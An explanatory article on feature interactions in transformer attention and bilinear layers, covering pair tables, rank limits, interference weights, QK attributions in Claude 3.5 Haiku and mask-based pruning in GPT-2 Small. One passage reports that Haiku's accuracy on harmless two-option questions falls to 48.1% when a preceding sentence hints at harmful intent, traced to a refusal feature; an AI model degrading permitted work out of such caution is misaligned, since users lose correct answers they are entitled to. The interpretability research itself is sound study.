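# Interactions between features in attention, gated MLPs and bilinear layers: how they are interpreted and whether few of them matter

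## Where models multiply features, and how many terms result

A feature interaction is an effect that depends on two or more properties of the input together. For example, the words "not" and "good" each shift the tone of a sentence, but the effect of "not good" isn't the sum of their separate effects. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, produce many such effects because some of their parts multiply a number that reflects one property by a number that reflects another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's output from its internal calculations, therefore have to account for pairs of properties and sometimes larger groups. A single component of a small model has hundreds of millions of possible pairs. People can hope to read and check the important ones if there are only a few, but if most pairs matter a little, a complete list would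 be close to useless.

### The residual stream, attention heads, MLPs and features

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, one more linear map turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

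An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each pair of positions, a head computes an attention score by mapping the vector at the current position to a query, mapping the vector at the same or an earlier position to a key, and taking the dot product of the two. The softmax function then turns the scores for all the keys into attention weights that add up to one, and the head copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. Queries and keys often have only 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands.

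Single coordinates of the residual stream seldom correspond to anything a person would recognize, so researchers describe the residual stream vector as a sum of features. A feature is a direction that stands for one property of the input, and its activation measures how strongly that property is present. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the vector from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) defines the encoder's activations as z = σ(xW + b), where σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its activation.

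The rebuilt vector is close to the original but not identical. Neuronpedia's page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* describes a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. With this dictionary, replacing the original vector with the rebuilt one raises the model's average prediction loss from 2.94 to 3.05.

### One contribution per feature, or one per pair

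Linear maps are easy to explain in terms of features. If a vector is a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, with activations a and directions f, then a linear map L turns it into a₁Lf₁ + a₂Lf₂. Each feature contributes one term, independently of the others, so a thousand features produce a thousand terms. The part of an attention head that copies information behaves this way once the attention weights are fixed.

The attention score does not, because features appear on both sides of the dot product. A head's query map and key map combine into one QK matrix, which takes two residual-stream vectors and returns a score. Writing both vectors as sums of features and multiplying out gives

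score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key position, and sᵢⱼ is a coefficient that depends only on the weights and the two features' directions. Each product aᵢbⱼsᵢⱼ is a pair term. The full array of coefficients sᵢⱼ is the head's pair table.

Take a dictionary of two features. Their activations are (2, 1) at the query and (1, 3) at the key, and the pair table has rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 2). Four pair terms result:

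| | Key feature 1 (activation 1) | Key feature 2 (activation 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature 1 (activation 2) | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 3 × (−0.5) = −3 |
| Query feature 2 (activation 1) | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 |

The score is 2 − 3 + 0 + 6 = 5. Even with only four terms, cancellation makes them hard to rank. The largest term, 6, misses the score by 1. Adding the second largest in magnitude, −3, gives 3, which misses by 2, so using more terms makes the approximation worse. Deleting query feature 1 removes the terms 2 and −3, but the score only moves from 5 to 6. Because large terms can cancel and barely change the total, a sound test of whether few terms matter has to measure the sum of the discarded terms.

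Liu and Deng's expansion also contains terms that multiply a feature by a constant bias, plus one term from the two biases alone. The SAE's error adds another component on each side. Most models normalize the residual stream before each attention head, which rescales the coefficients by an amount that varies with the input. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the pair table changes with the distance between the two tokens.

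The MLPs now in common use also multiply features. A gated MLP applies two linear maps to the same vector, passes one result through an activation function, multiplies the two element by element and maps the products back to the residual stream. SwiGLU, the usual version in current models, uses the Swish activation function. A bilinear layer omits the activation function, so linear operations and a three-way array of coefficients describe it completely. Sharkey (2023) proposed studying bilinear layers for this reason in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) report in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that these layers perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU at language modeling.

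With two features, one hidden unit of a bilinear layer computes

(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂)(v₁a₁ + v₂a₂) = w₁v₁a₁² + (w₁v₂ + w₂v₁)a₁a₂ + w₂v₂a₂²

Both readings come from the same position, so a feature can multiply itself, and the two mixed products merge into one. Only the sum w₁v₂ + w₂v₁ affects the output. Pearce and colleagues therefore split it evenly between the two mixed entries, which gives a symmetric array for each output, called the interaction matrix. An attention head has no such symmetry, because having feature i at the query and feature j at the key differs from the reverse.

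### Counting the pairs

A dictionary of 16,384 features has 16,384² ordered pairs, about 268 million, and an attention head has a coefficient for each one. In a bilinear layer the order doesn't matter, which leaves about 134 million pairs, including each feature with itself, but every output has its own coefficient for each pair. If a dictionary of the same size describes the layer's output, the total is about 2.2 trillion coefficients. These figures are for one head and one layer. Stacking layers produces even more terms, because a second multiplication acts on features that are already products.

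Most of these coefficients don't matter for any particular text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for Google's newer Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*, and on the page *gemma scope 2 4b it* Google recommends, for most purposes, a setting in which 30 to 60 features are active at a time. With 50 active at the query and 50 at the key, each head has 2,500 pair terms for each pair of tokens, or about one in 107,000 entries of the table. Including a bias and an error component on each side makes 52², or 2,704. In a bilinear layer, 50 active features form 1,275 distinct products, each of which can contribute to any output.

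The pair table grows with the square of the dictionary's size. Google's widest dictionaries in this release have about a million features, which means about a trillion ordered pairs per head. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, mention dictionaries with tens of millions of features and worry that researchers will ultimately need billions. The number of pair terms on one input grows instead with the square of the number of active features, which the person training the SAE can limit. A wider dictionary therefore need not produce more terms for a given sentence, but it does make a description of the head's behavior on all sentences much longer.

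### Why the table is rarely empty

We can't expect nearly all of the 268 million coefficients to be zero, even though most pairs of properties are unrelated, because the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has about two thousand dimensions, so at most about two thousand directions in it can be perpendicular to one another, and the dictionary has eight times as many. *Toy models of superposition* (2022) showed in small networks that when features are sparse, a network can represent more of them than it has dimensions, but the features then interfere with one another.

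The interference carries over to the pair table. Suppose a head's weights give query feature A and key feature B a coefficient of 1, and the direction of an unrelated feature C has a cosine of 0.2 with that of A. Then C and B get a coefficient of 0.2, unless something else in the weights cancels it. Olah and colleagues call these unintended coefficients interference weights. In their toy model, which passes 128 features through 16 dimensions, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

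The same thing happens in a trained language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wrote out the direct weights among the tokens, positions, features and outputs of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which came to about 331 million entries. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

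### Why the table is far from free

Although the pair table is full, a head cannot set its entries independently. Liu and Deng compute each entry as a dot product between two vectors of the head's dimension: the direction of feature i after the query map, and the direction of feature j after the key map. If the first set of vectors forms the rows of a matrix Q and the second forms the rows of a matrix K, the pair table is QKᵀ, up to a constant scale. With a head dimension of 128, the table's rank is at most 128, so each of its 16,384 rows is a weighted sum of the same 128 rows. About 4.2 million numbers are enough to specify any such table, which is 1.6% of the number of entries.

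The maximum rank is higher for a bilinear layer. Each hidden unit contributes a symmetric matrix of rank at most two, but an output feature combines many hidden units, so its interaction matrix can have a rank as high as the width of the residual stream.

The rank limit also rules out some very simple tables. A head that scored 1 for every feature the query and key share, and 0 for every other pair, would have a table with ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This table has only one non-zero entry per feature, but its rank is 16,384, so a head of dimension 128 cannot produce it.

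A head whose table of coefficients has rank 128 cannot cleanly match thousands of unrelated features at once. For any table of rank r, the sum of the squared entries is at least the square of the diagonal's sum, divided by r. With ones on the diagonal and r = 128, the off-diagonal entries must therefore have a root-mean-square size of at least about 0.088. Suppose 50 features are active at each position, all with activation 1, and the two positions share just one of them. The shared feature contributes 1 to the score, while the other 2,499 pair terms, if they are typical in size and random in sign, add up to roughly 4.4 in either direction. Small coefficients are therefore not safe to ignore merely because each one is small.

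### Four meanings of "few interactions matter"

Researchers who report that a model relies on few interactions may have any of four properties in mind.

In the simplest sense, few interactions matter if the pair table has few large entries. This is a property of the weights, so it doesn't depend on the input. It is also the easiest sense to misread, because a large coefficient has no effect if its two features are never active together. Turner and colleagues found that removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the model's output increased prediction loss by only about 0.01 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead increased it far more. Even after pruning by effect, tens of millions of weights remained.

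A weaker property is that only a few pair terms are large on a given input. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) expands a single attention score and lists its terms by magnitude. The list of large terms can be short for every sentence even when the table has no small entries, provided that a few strongly active features dominate each time. But the lists for different sentences may have nothing in common, in which case they don't give a compact description of the head.

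Low rank is a different property. A matrix has low rank if a few directions are enough to rebuild it, and those directions may be mixtures of many features. Pearce and colleagues look for low rank in the eigenvectors of interaction matrices, while Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space of queries and keys into low-rank parts that people can interpret. Every attention head's interaction matrix has rank at most the head dimension, so finding low rank is only informative when the rank is well below that limit.

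The last meaning concerns the model's output and can be studied without knowing its features or weights. An experimenter masks the input words in every combination and writes the output as a sum with one term for each set of words. Each term, called a Möbius coefficient, is the part of the output that appears only when the whole set is present. Twenty words give just over a million terms, and the question is how many are nonzero. Even if few are, the model may still compute many pair terms internally, because later layers can cancel or merge what a head computes.

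Low rank and few entries are the two properties most easily taken for one another. Compare these four-by-four tables:

| All ones | Identity |
|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 |

The table of ones has no zeros, but its rank is 1, so the score is the sum of the query activations multiplied by the sum of the key activations. The identity has only four non-zero entries, yet its rank is 4, the highest possible, and changing directions cannot reduce it.

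Gemma 2 2B contains something very like the table of ones. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams*, a post by an independent researcher, lists the strongest entries in the pair tables of two heads in layer 13, leaving out the effect of position. In head 7, features labeled as LaTeX formatting and conjunctions form a block with rows (0.286, −0.285) and (−0.273, 0.271). The second row is almost exactly −0.95 times the first, so a single term reproduces the block to within a few percent. This term is the LaTeX activation minus the conjunction activation at one position, multiplied by the same difference at the other position and by a coefficient of about 0.28. A count of large entries would record four interactions instead of one, because all four entries rank among the dozen largest in the head's table.

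## Explaining one attention score at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When a language model copies a name from earlier in a text, its attention weights show which token the name came from, but not why the model attended to that token. A researcher can find the reason by picking one head and two tokens, computing every pair term for them and reading the largest.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small, an older open model, using dictionaries of 24,576 features (*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, 2024). One of their example sentences contains "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", an induction head (a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and attends to what followed it) attends to the first "M". The largest pair terms paired a "Web" feature at the query with a key feature that marks tokens preceded by "Web". Another head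 attends to square brackets whatever the current token is, which they traced mainly to a constant bias instead of a query feature. They warned that their analysis was specific to certain inputs and might not generalize.

Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and called the results QK attributions. They wanted to fill a gap in attribution graphs, Anthropic's diagrams of how features in one layer activate features in later layers, which had held the attention weights fixed. If a prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended in "Aunt", the earlier graph led from "Sally" features straight to the prediction "Sally" without showing why the model had picked that token.

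### Nine kinds of term

The features, the bias and the SAE's error at the query each multiply the same three kinds of component at the key. This gives nine kinds of term, from products of two features to the product of the two errors. The terms add up exactly to the score, but the features don't necessarily explain it, because the largest terms may contain an error component, which nobody can interpret.

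Normalization complicates the expansion because it divides the vector by a measure of its size, which depends on all the features. Kamath and colleagues therefore use a linear approximation of this step. The simplest version fixes the divisor at its value on the given input. Suppose two perpendicular features have activations 3 and 4, so the vector has length 5, and the model divides by the length. The features then contribute 0.6 and 0.8. Without the second feature, the length would be 3 and the first feature would contribute 1. A pair term is therefore a correct share of the score on this input, but not exactly how much the score would change if one of the two features were removed.

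### A large term can change nothing

The softmax compares each score with those of all the other keys:

weight on key j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Adding the same number c to all of a query's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(c). Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, uses this fact to subtract the query's average score over all keys from each score. *WildCat* (2026), a paper on faster approximations of attention, uses it to shift every key by the average key. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) finds that in a vision model, the part common to all keys adds the same amount to every score.

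The same reasoning applies to a single pair term, aᵢbⱼsᵢⱼ. The query activation aᵢ and the coefficient sᵢⱼ are the same for every key, if we ignore position encodings and differences in normalization. The term therefore doesn't affect where the head attends when feature j is equally active at every key. Terms that contain the key-side bias don't affect it either. The query-side bias can, because it multiplies key features that vary from token to token. This is how a head can favor brackets regardless of the query.

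Take a query with three keys and two pair terms, P and Q:

| | Key A | Key B | Key C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term P | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Term Q | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Attention weight | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

P ranks first by size among the terms for key A. But deleting P leaves all three attention weights unchanged, while deleting Q makes each of them one third. Subtracting each term's average over the keys would correct the ranking, because P would fall to 0 and Q would be 1.33 at key A.

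Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain the attention pattern, because the pattern depends on competition between positions. They can compute the terms, including negative ones, for every key, but have to look through them by hand to find the important inhibitory effects.

A head that Anthropic researchers later studied in the same model shows how much this can matter. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. They then compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting the averages. A country's query had a cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. The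 head apparently picks out the foreign city by lowering the scores of the country's own cities. A list of pair terms for the country and the foreign city could easily miss this, since the decisive terms are in the scores of the other cities.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) account for the competition by ranking contributions according to their effect on the attention weight after the softmax. Each contribution is the output of one earlier component along one direction of the head's QK matrix, rather than an SAE feature. They remove the contributions from the top down until the weight falls below a threshold. On a task in which Gemma 2 2B has to name the right one of two people, the resulting graphs have 215 edges on average, compared with 7,086 for an earlier method that used a linear stand-in for the softmax. The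 new method also defines contributions more narrowly, so the softmax may not account for the whole reduction. The set of contributions whose removal pushes the weight below the threshold can also be much smaller than the set needed to reproduce the weight.

### Finding the heads behind an effect

Explaining a score is only worthwhile if the head contributes to the output, and in a deep model it is hard to tell which heads do. A feature can influence another feature ten layers later through any chain of heads in between. If each layer has 16 heads, information can pass through one of them or skip attention at each layer, which gives 17¹⁰ routes, or about two trillion, without counting the different token positions each route could pass through.

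Kamath and colleagues avoid this explosion by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between features in adjacent layers. Each edge crosses a single attention layer, so each path along it contains at most one head. Several heads in that layer can contribute to the same edge, but they are few enough to list.

Kamath and colleagues also tried SAEs on the outputs of the attention layers, and trained replacements for those layers called multi-token transcoders. Both also cut the paths to length one, but their reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graphs. The method they chose has a drawback too, because an MLP now lies between the features of adjacent layers and effects that pass through it are no longer linear. They estimate these effects with gradients, and the estimates may be valid only close to the prompt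 in question.

For the part of an edge that runs through attention, they compute a "head loading" for each head h:

loading = aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) × attentionₕ(pₛ, pₜ)

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, and pₛ and pₜ are their positions. The matrices Vₕ and Oₕ determine what the head reads from the source position and writes to the target position. The expression in parentheses measures how far the source feature, after passing through the head, points in the target feature's direction.

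Suppose the activations are 2 and 3, and the term in parentheses equals 0.5 for each of two heads. If the first head gives the source token a weight of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.05, their loadings are 2.4 and 0.15. The first head accounts for nearly all of the effect, so its score is the one to expand into pair terms.

### Repeating a name

The "Aunt Sally" prompt reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and Haiku continues with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that it does this in two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend back to "Aunt" and record that the previous token was "Aunt". Their scores come mainly from "first name" features at the query and, at the key, features for titles that precede a name. At the second "Aunt", a small set of heads then attends to "Sally". These heads seem to combine a search for any name with a search for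 names of aunts and uncles.

To test the second step, the researchers selected heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where these heads compute their attention scores, so the information the heads copy stayed the same. When they removed the features, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

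The number of heads is surprisingly large for copying one name. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to the token, heads in later layers compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. An explanation of one head's score can therefore be correct even if changing that head alone barely affects the output.

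A variant of the prompt has "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary". Here "Mary" features at the query interact with "token after Mary" features at the key. Separately, "name of aunt or uncle" features interact with each other. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle". The main terms thus form a two-by-two block with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere:

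| | Token after "Mary" | Name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | large | small |
| Name of aunt or uncle | small | large |

In a table of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same row, so two large diagonal entries would require sizable cross terms. This table's rank is at least 2. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification, because several other kinds of interaction also contribute. One is between the query-side bias and generic name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names in any context.

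Two is a lower limit, and Haiku's full attention scores may have a much higher rank. In 16 open models, Lee found that 20 components capture more than 90% of the variance in a head's scores on a text, after subtracting each query's average. That rank is low for texts of up to 1,024 tokens, but it doesn't mean that 20 feature pairs would be enough.

The method also helped with a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), which Haiku normally answers with "grand". Suppressing "opposite" features at the query moved Haiku's answer toward "petit" and synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features at the key had a similar but weaker effect.

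### Choosing an answer

Another prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The earlier graph connected the letter B in the question to the letter B in the answer but didn't show how the model chose it. With QK attributions, Kamath and colleagues found heads that respond to "correct answer" features at the key. The query-side bias gives these heads a constant preference for correct answers, and features for an upcoming multiple-choice answer strengthen that preference. The researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and injected them into option A or C, and report that this confirmed the mechanism. They couldn't trace how the "correct answer" features arise, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

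Models probably don't answer all multiple-choice questions this way. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests Llama 3 models on prompts that list the options before the question. In these prompts, a feature on an option can't mark it as correct, because a token can't receive information from the question that follows it. On three combinations of model and task, accuracy exceeded 90% whether the options or the question came first, and nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer. This suggests a mechanism that doesn't need "correct answer" features on the options. It doesn't refute the result for Haiku, since the post covers no Claude models and, as noted in the post, the same heads might run different mechanisms for the two orders.

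The November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) extends the case from a single prompt to 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answers correctly. When a sentence before the question suggests that the user intends harm, accuracy drops to 48.1%. The "correct answer" features are usually still more active on the correct option, but the heads often attend to the wrong one. The researchers traced this to a negative interaction between key features for harmful content and a query feature for refusing and offering an alternative. Suppressing the query feature raised accuracy to 93%, even when they suppressed it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads.

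The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so if the harm features were equally active on both options, they would lower both scores by the same amount and leave the head's preference unchanged. For this explanation to hold, they must be more active on the correct option, at least in the questions that Haiku gets wrong. In one experiment that fits this, strengthening the harm features on the incorrect option restored accuracy to 81%. But weakening them on the correct option didn't consistently help, and Anthropic notes that error components also interact with the refusal feature in ways it hasn't worked out.

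The study also compared the negative pair with 1,000 random pairs. In one of the heads, its coefficient was 3.4 standard deviations below their average. If the coefficients followed a bell curve, about one pair in 3,000 would be at least that negative. A dictionary of ten million features, the size used in *HeadVis*, would then have more than 30 billion such pairs. The coefficient alone therefore couldn't have singled out this interaction, and the steering results are much stronger evidence for it.

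### Checking a statement

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that two groups of heads compare the color with the banana directly. They had expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare, but found no clear evidence of that. In the "concordance heads", the pair of yellow and banana raises the attention score and the pair of red and banana lowers it. In the "discordance heads", the signs are reversed. The information each group copies leads to features for plausible or discordant statements, which lead to the answer.

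In the yellow version, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature at the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also changed the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. The researchers suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct and be rejected if it fails any of them.

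The same heads appear to check sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, a feature at "23" for numbers five apart interacts with the "5" feature. If the 5 becomes a 6, the contributions change sign in both groups.

This head doesn't seem to rely on a handful of special pairs. Kamath and colleagues found that the coefficients between features, like the eigenvalues of the QK matrices, tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. In the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah explains that positive eigenvalues in an induction head indicate that the head matches each feature at the query with its counterpart at the key, so the large entries of its table lie roughly along the diagonal. A concordance head may likewise use a very large number of pairs to apply one general test of whether two things go together.

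### The interventions change features, not pairs

The evidence for these cases goes beyond the ranked lists, because the researchers changed the heads' inputs and the output changed as expected. But scaling a key feature changes every pair term that contains it. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, it changes every term that pairs "name of aunt or uncle" with anything at the query. The result shows that this feature matters to these heads, but its partner is still inferred from the ranked list. To test a single pair, a researcher would have to subtract its term from the score and leave the rest unchanged.

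The labels also make the interactions look fewer than they are, because Kamath and colleagues often group several features with similar meanings under one label. If the query label and the key label each cover five features, one labeled interaction contains 25 pair terms.

They also don't report how much of a score the top pairs account for, or how well those pairs alone would reproduce the attention weights. They chose the prompts themselves, and Haiku may compute many other scores from a large number of small terms. Other researchers have trained masks that keep only some of the pairs, but a list ranked by size has no clear cutoff. The Haiku cases are therefore weak evidence that few pair terms matter on a given input.

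An earlier attempt at Anthropic, *Progress on Attention*, gives some reason for doubt. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained query and key features in matched pairs, so that each query feature could interact only with its partner. They struggled to reproduce a head's attention pattern closely with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reproduced pattern, and adding more pairs didn't help. The researchers suspected that a reasonable number of such simple pairs may not be enough, but they couldn't rule out a training problem.

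### The same heads on other texts

HeadVis, Luger and colleagues' tool, computes QK attributions for any two tokens a user selects and displays an attention head's behavior across a large sample of text. Many of its explanations are easy to follow. For example, one head performs induction on rhymes instead of words, attending in a poem from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The leading feature pair joins a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line to a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

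The multiple-choice head was harder to interpret. None of the examples that activate it most are multiple-choice questions. It also helps with sentiment classification and dialogue, where it attends to whatever content the model is about to repeat. The features for these tasks don't overlap. For example, the query feature for a multiple-choice answer is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. Each prompt has a short list of leading feature pairs, but the lists have no pairs in common.

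The head's weights may offer a shorter description than all these lists together. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the key weights and looked for other features with similar keys. They found features that mark relevant content in other contexts, though in the residual stream these are almost perpendicular to one another. Their best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they examined only a handful of examples.

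Even when the feature pairs are clear, they may not reveal the rule a head follows. Haiku's tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit ending, and an early head attends from the ending back to the "1". On each example, the attributions paired a feature for the particular ending with a feature for "1", which suggested that the head treats all these years alike. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

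## Finding the feature pairs that matter across all inputs

A list of leading pair terms explains only one attention score, so a new sentence requires a new list. To describe a head's behavior on any text, researchers need to know which entries of its pair table matter overall. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, made an early attempt to find these entries in layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small. They trained new dictionaries for each attention layer, then removed as many entries from the pair table as they could without disturbing the attention pattern. They report removing more than 99.9% of the entries, but most of that reduction comes from features that never became active.

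### Dictionaries fitted to the attention pattern

An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct the whole residual stream vector, including information that the next attention layer never uses. Even a network that reconstructed only the queries and keys would waste some of its capacity, because much of the variation in scores barely changes the attention weights after the softmax. Suppose three keys have scores of 10, 0 and −5. Raising the last score to −2 changes that key's attention weight from 0.0000003 to 0.000006, which makes no practical difference.

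Wynroe and Sharkey therefore trained two dictionaries of 2,400 features each to reproduce the attention pattern itself. Both read the normalized residual stream. One produces the queries for all 12 heads in the layer and the other produces the keys. The main training loss is the KL divergence between the original attention weights and those computed from the rebuilt queries and keys, which measures how much the two distributions differ. A penalty keeps the number of active features low.

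Rotating all of a head's queries and keys in the same way doesn't change their dot products. With the main loss alone, the dictionaries could therefore reproduce the attention weights perfectly from queries and keys very different from the model's own. Two further losses prevent this by pairing the rebuilt queries with the model's original keys, and the original queries with the rebuilt keys.

After training, each dictionary had 14 to 20 features active at a time. Two tokens produce roughly 200 to 400 pair terms in each head, far fewer than the 2,500 they would produce with 50 active features each.

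### Why the largest coefficients can be irrelevant

Wynroe and Sharkey give two reasons for not computing the pair table from these dictionaries and reading off its largest entries. First, a coefficient doesn't reflect how strongly its features are usually active. Second, the two features may never interact, because they can only do so when the query feature is active at the same token as the key feature or at a later one.

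For example, suppose one pair of features has a coefficient of 3 but the two are never active together in any text. Another pair has a coefficient of 0.5 and is often active together, with activations of 2 and 4. The first pair contributes nothing to any score, while the second contributes 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 4 each time. Sorting by coefficient would still rank the first pair higher.

Training naturally produces such pairs, because a model learns only from its errors on the training texts. If two features never occur together in those texts, no error reduces their coefficient. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that a model may even benefit from this, because the directions of such features can overlap without doing harm.

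Olah and colleagues produced a similar effect in a toy model with two sets of 100 features, in which features from different sets were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. These negative weights are harmless because they lower outputs that should be zero, and the model replaces negative outputs with zero. In an attention head, a large coefficient between features that are never active together is harmless whatever its sign.

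*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that in a large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, many weights linking features in different layers also had no effect over millions of tokens, because the two features were never active together.

### Masking the pair table

Wynroe and Sharkey used data to decide which pairs to keep. They computed the full pair table, with 2,400 × 2,400 entries for each of 12 heads, or about 69 million per layer. They multiplied each entry by its own adjustable number, initially 1. They trained these numbers, called a mask, so that as many as possible became zero while the attention weights stayed close to the originals.

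The penalty on the mask grows roughly with the square root of each mask value, so it favors setting small values to zero. Lowering a value from 0.01 to zero reduces the penalty as much as lowering one from 1 to 0.81. The penalty can also remove any pair of features that never occur together, however large their coefficient.

The mask left between 25,000 and 51,000 entries per layer. When the resulting attention patterns replaced the originals, GPT-2 Small recovered almost all of the performance that it loses when the pattern is set to zero. Wynroe and Sharkey note that losing the pattern hurts the model less than losing other components does, so this is a fairly easy test.

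Some of the surviving pairs match what earlier researchers found by hand. Layer 10 has one head that copies names from earlier in the text and another that suppresses such copying. In both heads, the most active pair joined a key feature for names to a query feature for contexts in which a name is likely to come next. Because the two heads have opposite effects on the output, the pair explains where they attend but not what they do with the name. Another query feature directs attention from titles to the same names. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that GPT-2 Small may have several name-copying heads because each specializes in different contexts.

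### Dead features account for most of the reduction

Between about 80% and 95% of the features in each dictionary died, meaning that they stopped becoming active at all. Every pair that contains a dead feature is useless, so the mask can remove it at no cost. A fairer measure is the share of entries that the mask kept among pairs of live features. Wynroe and Sharkey give the number of live features for each layer but only a range for the number of entries kept, so the last column shows the lowest and highest possible shares:

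| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Live entries in 12 heads | Share of the full table | Share of live entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,472 | 1.3% | 2.8–5.6% |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,304 | 0.7% | 5.2–10.6% |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,509,840 | 2.2% | 1.7–3.4% |

About 98 to 99% of the table's entries are useless because they involve dead features. The mask removed 89 to 98% of the remaining entries, so it kept 2 to 11% of them. A footnote in the post gives the kept share as 10 to 20%, which doesn't match the published counts. Both figures are far higher than the share of the full table that was kept, which is 0.04 to 0.07%.

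The percentage of entries removed also depends on the size of the dictionaries, which is an arbitrary choice. The number of live features hardly changed when Wynroe and Sharkey varied the dictionary size. Doubling both dictionaries would quadruple the number of entries in the table, so if the live features and the kept entries stayed the same, the share removed would rise from about 99.93% to 99.98% without any change in the head.

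After masking, each live query feature kept on average about 8 to 30 partners in each head. This is sparse, but understanding one layer of a very small model would still mean reading tens of thousands of entries. Wynroe and Sharkey counted the entries left in the table, not the pair terms left on a typical input. If the mask kept active pairs at the same rate as other live pairs, between 3 and 42 of the original 200 to 400 terms would remain on a typical input. The true number is probably higher, because pairs that are often active are more likely to matter.

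Wynroe and Sharkey take the small number of live features as partial evidence that attention scores depend on only a few of the features in the residual stream. They also suspect that they trained the dictionaries poorly because, unlike other researchers, they didn't revive dead features during training.

The surviving features were also active unusually often. With 14 to 20 features active per token, the average surviving query feature in layer 2 was active on 10 to 14% of tokens, compared with 0.3% in a dictionary where 50 of 16,384 features are active per token. A dictionary with few, frequently active features has fewer pairs to list, but each feature tends to be harder to label.

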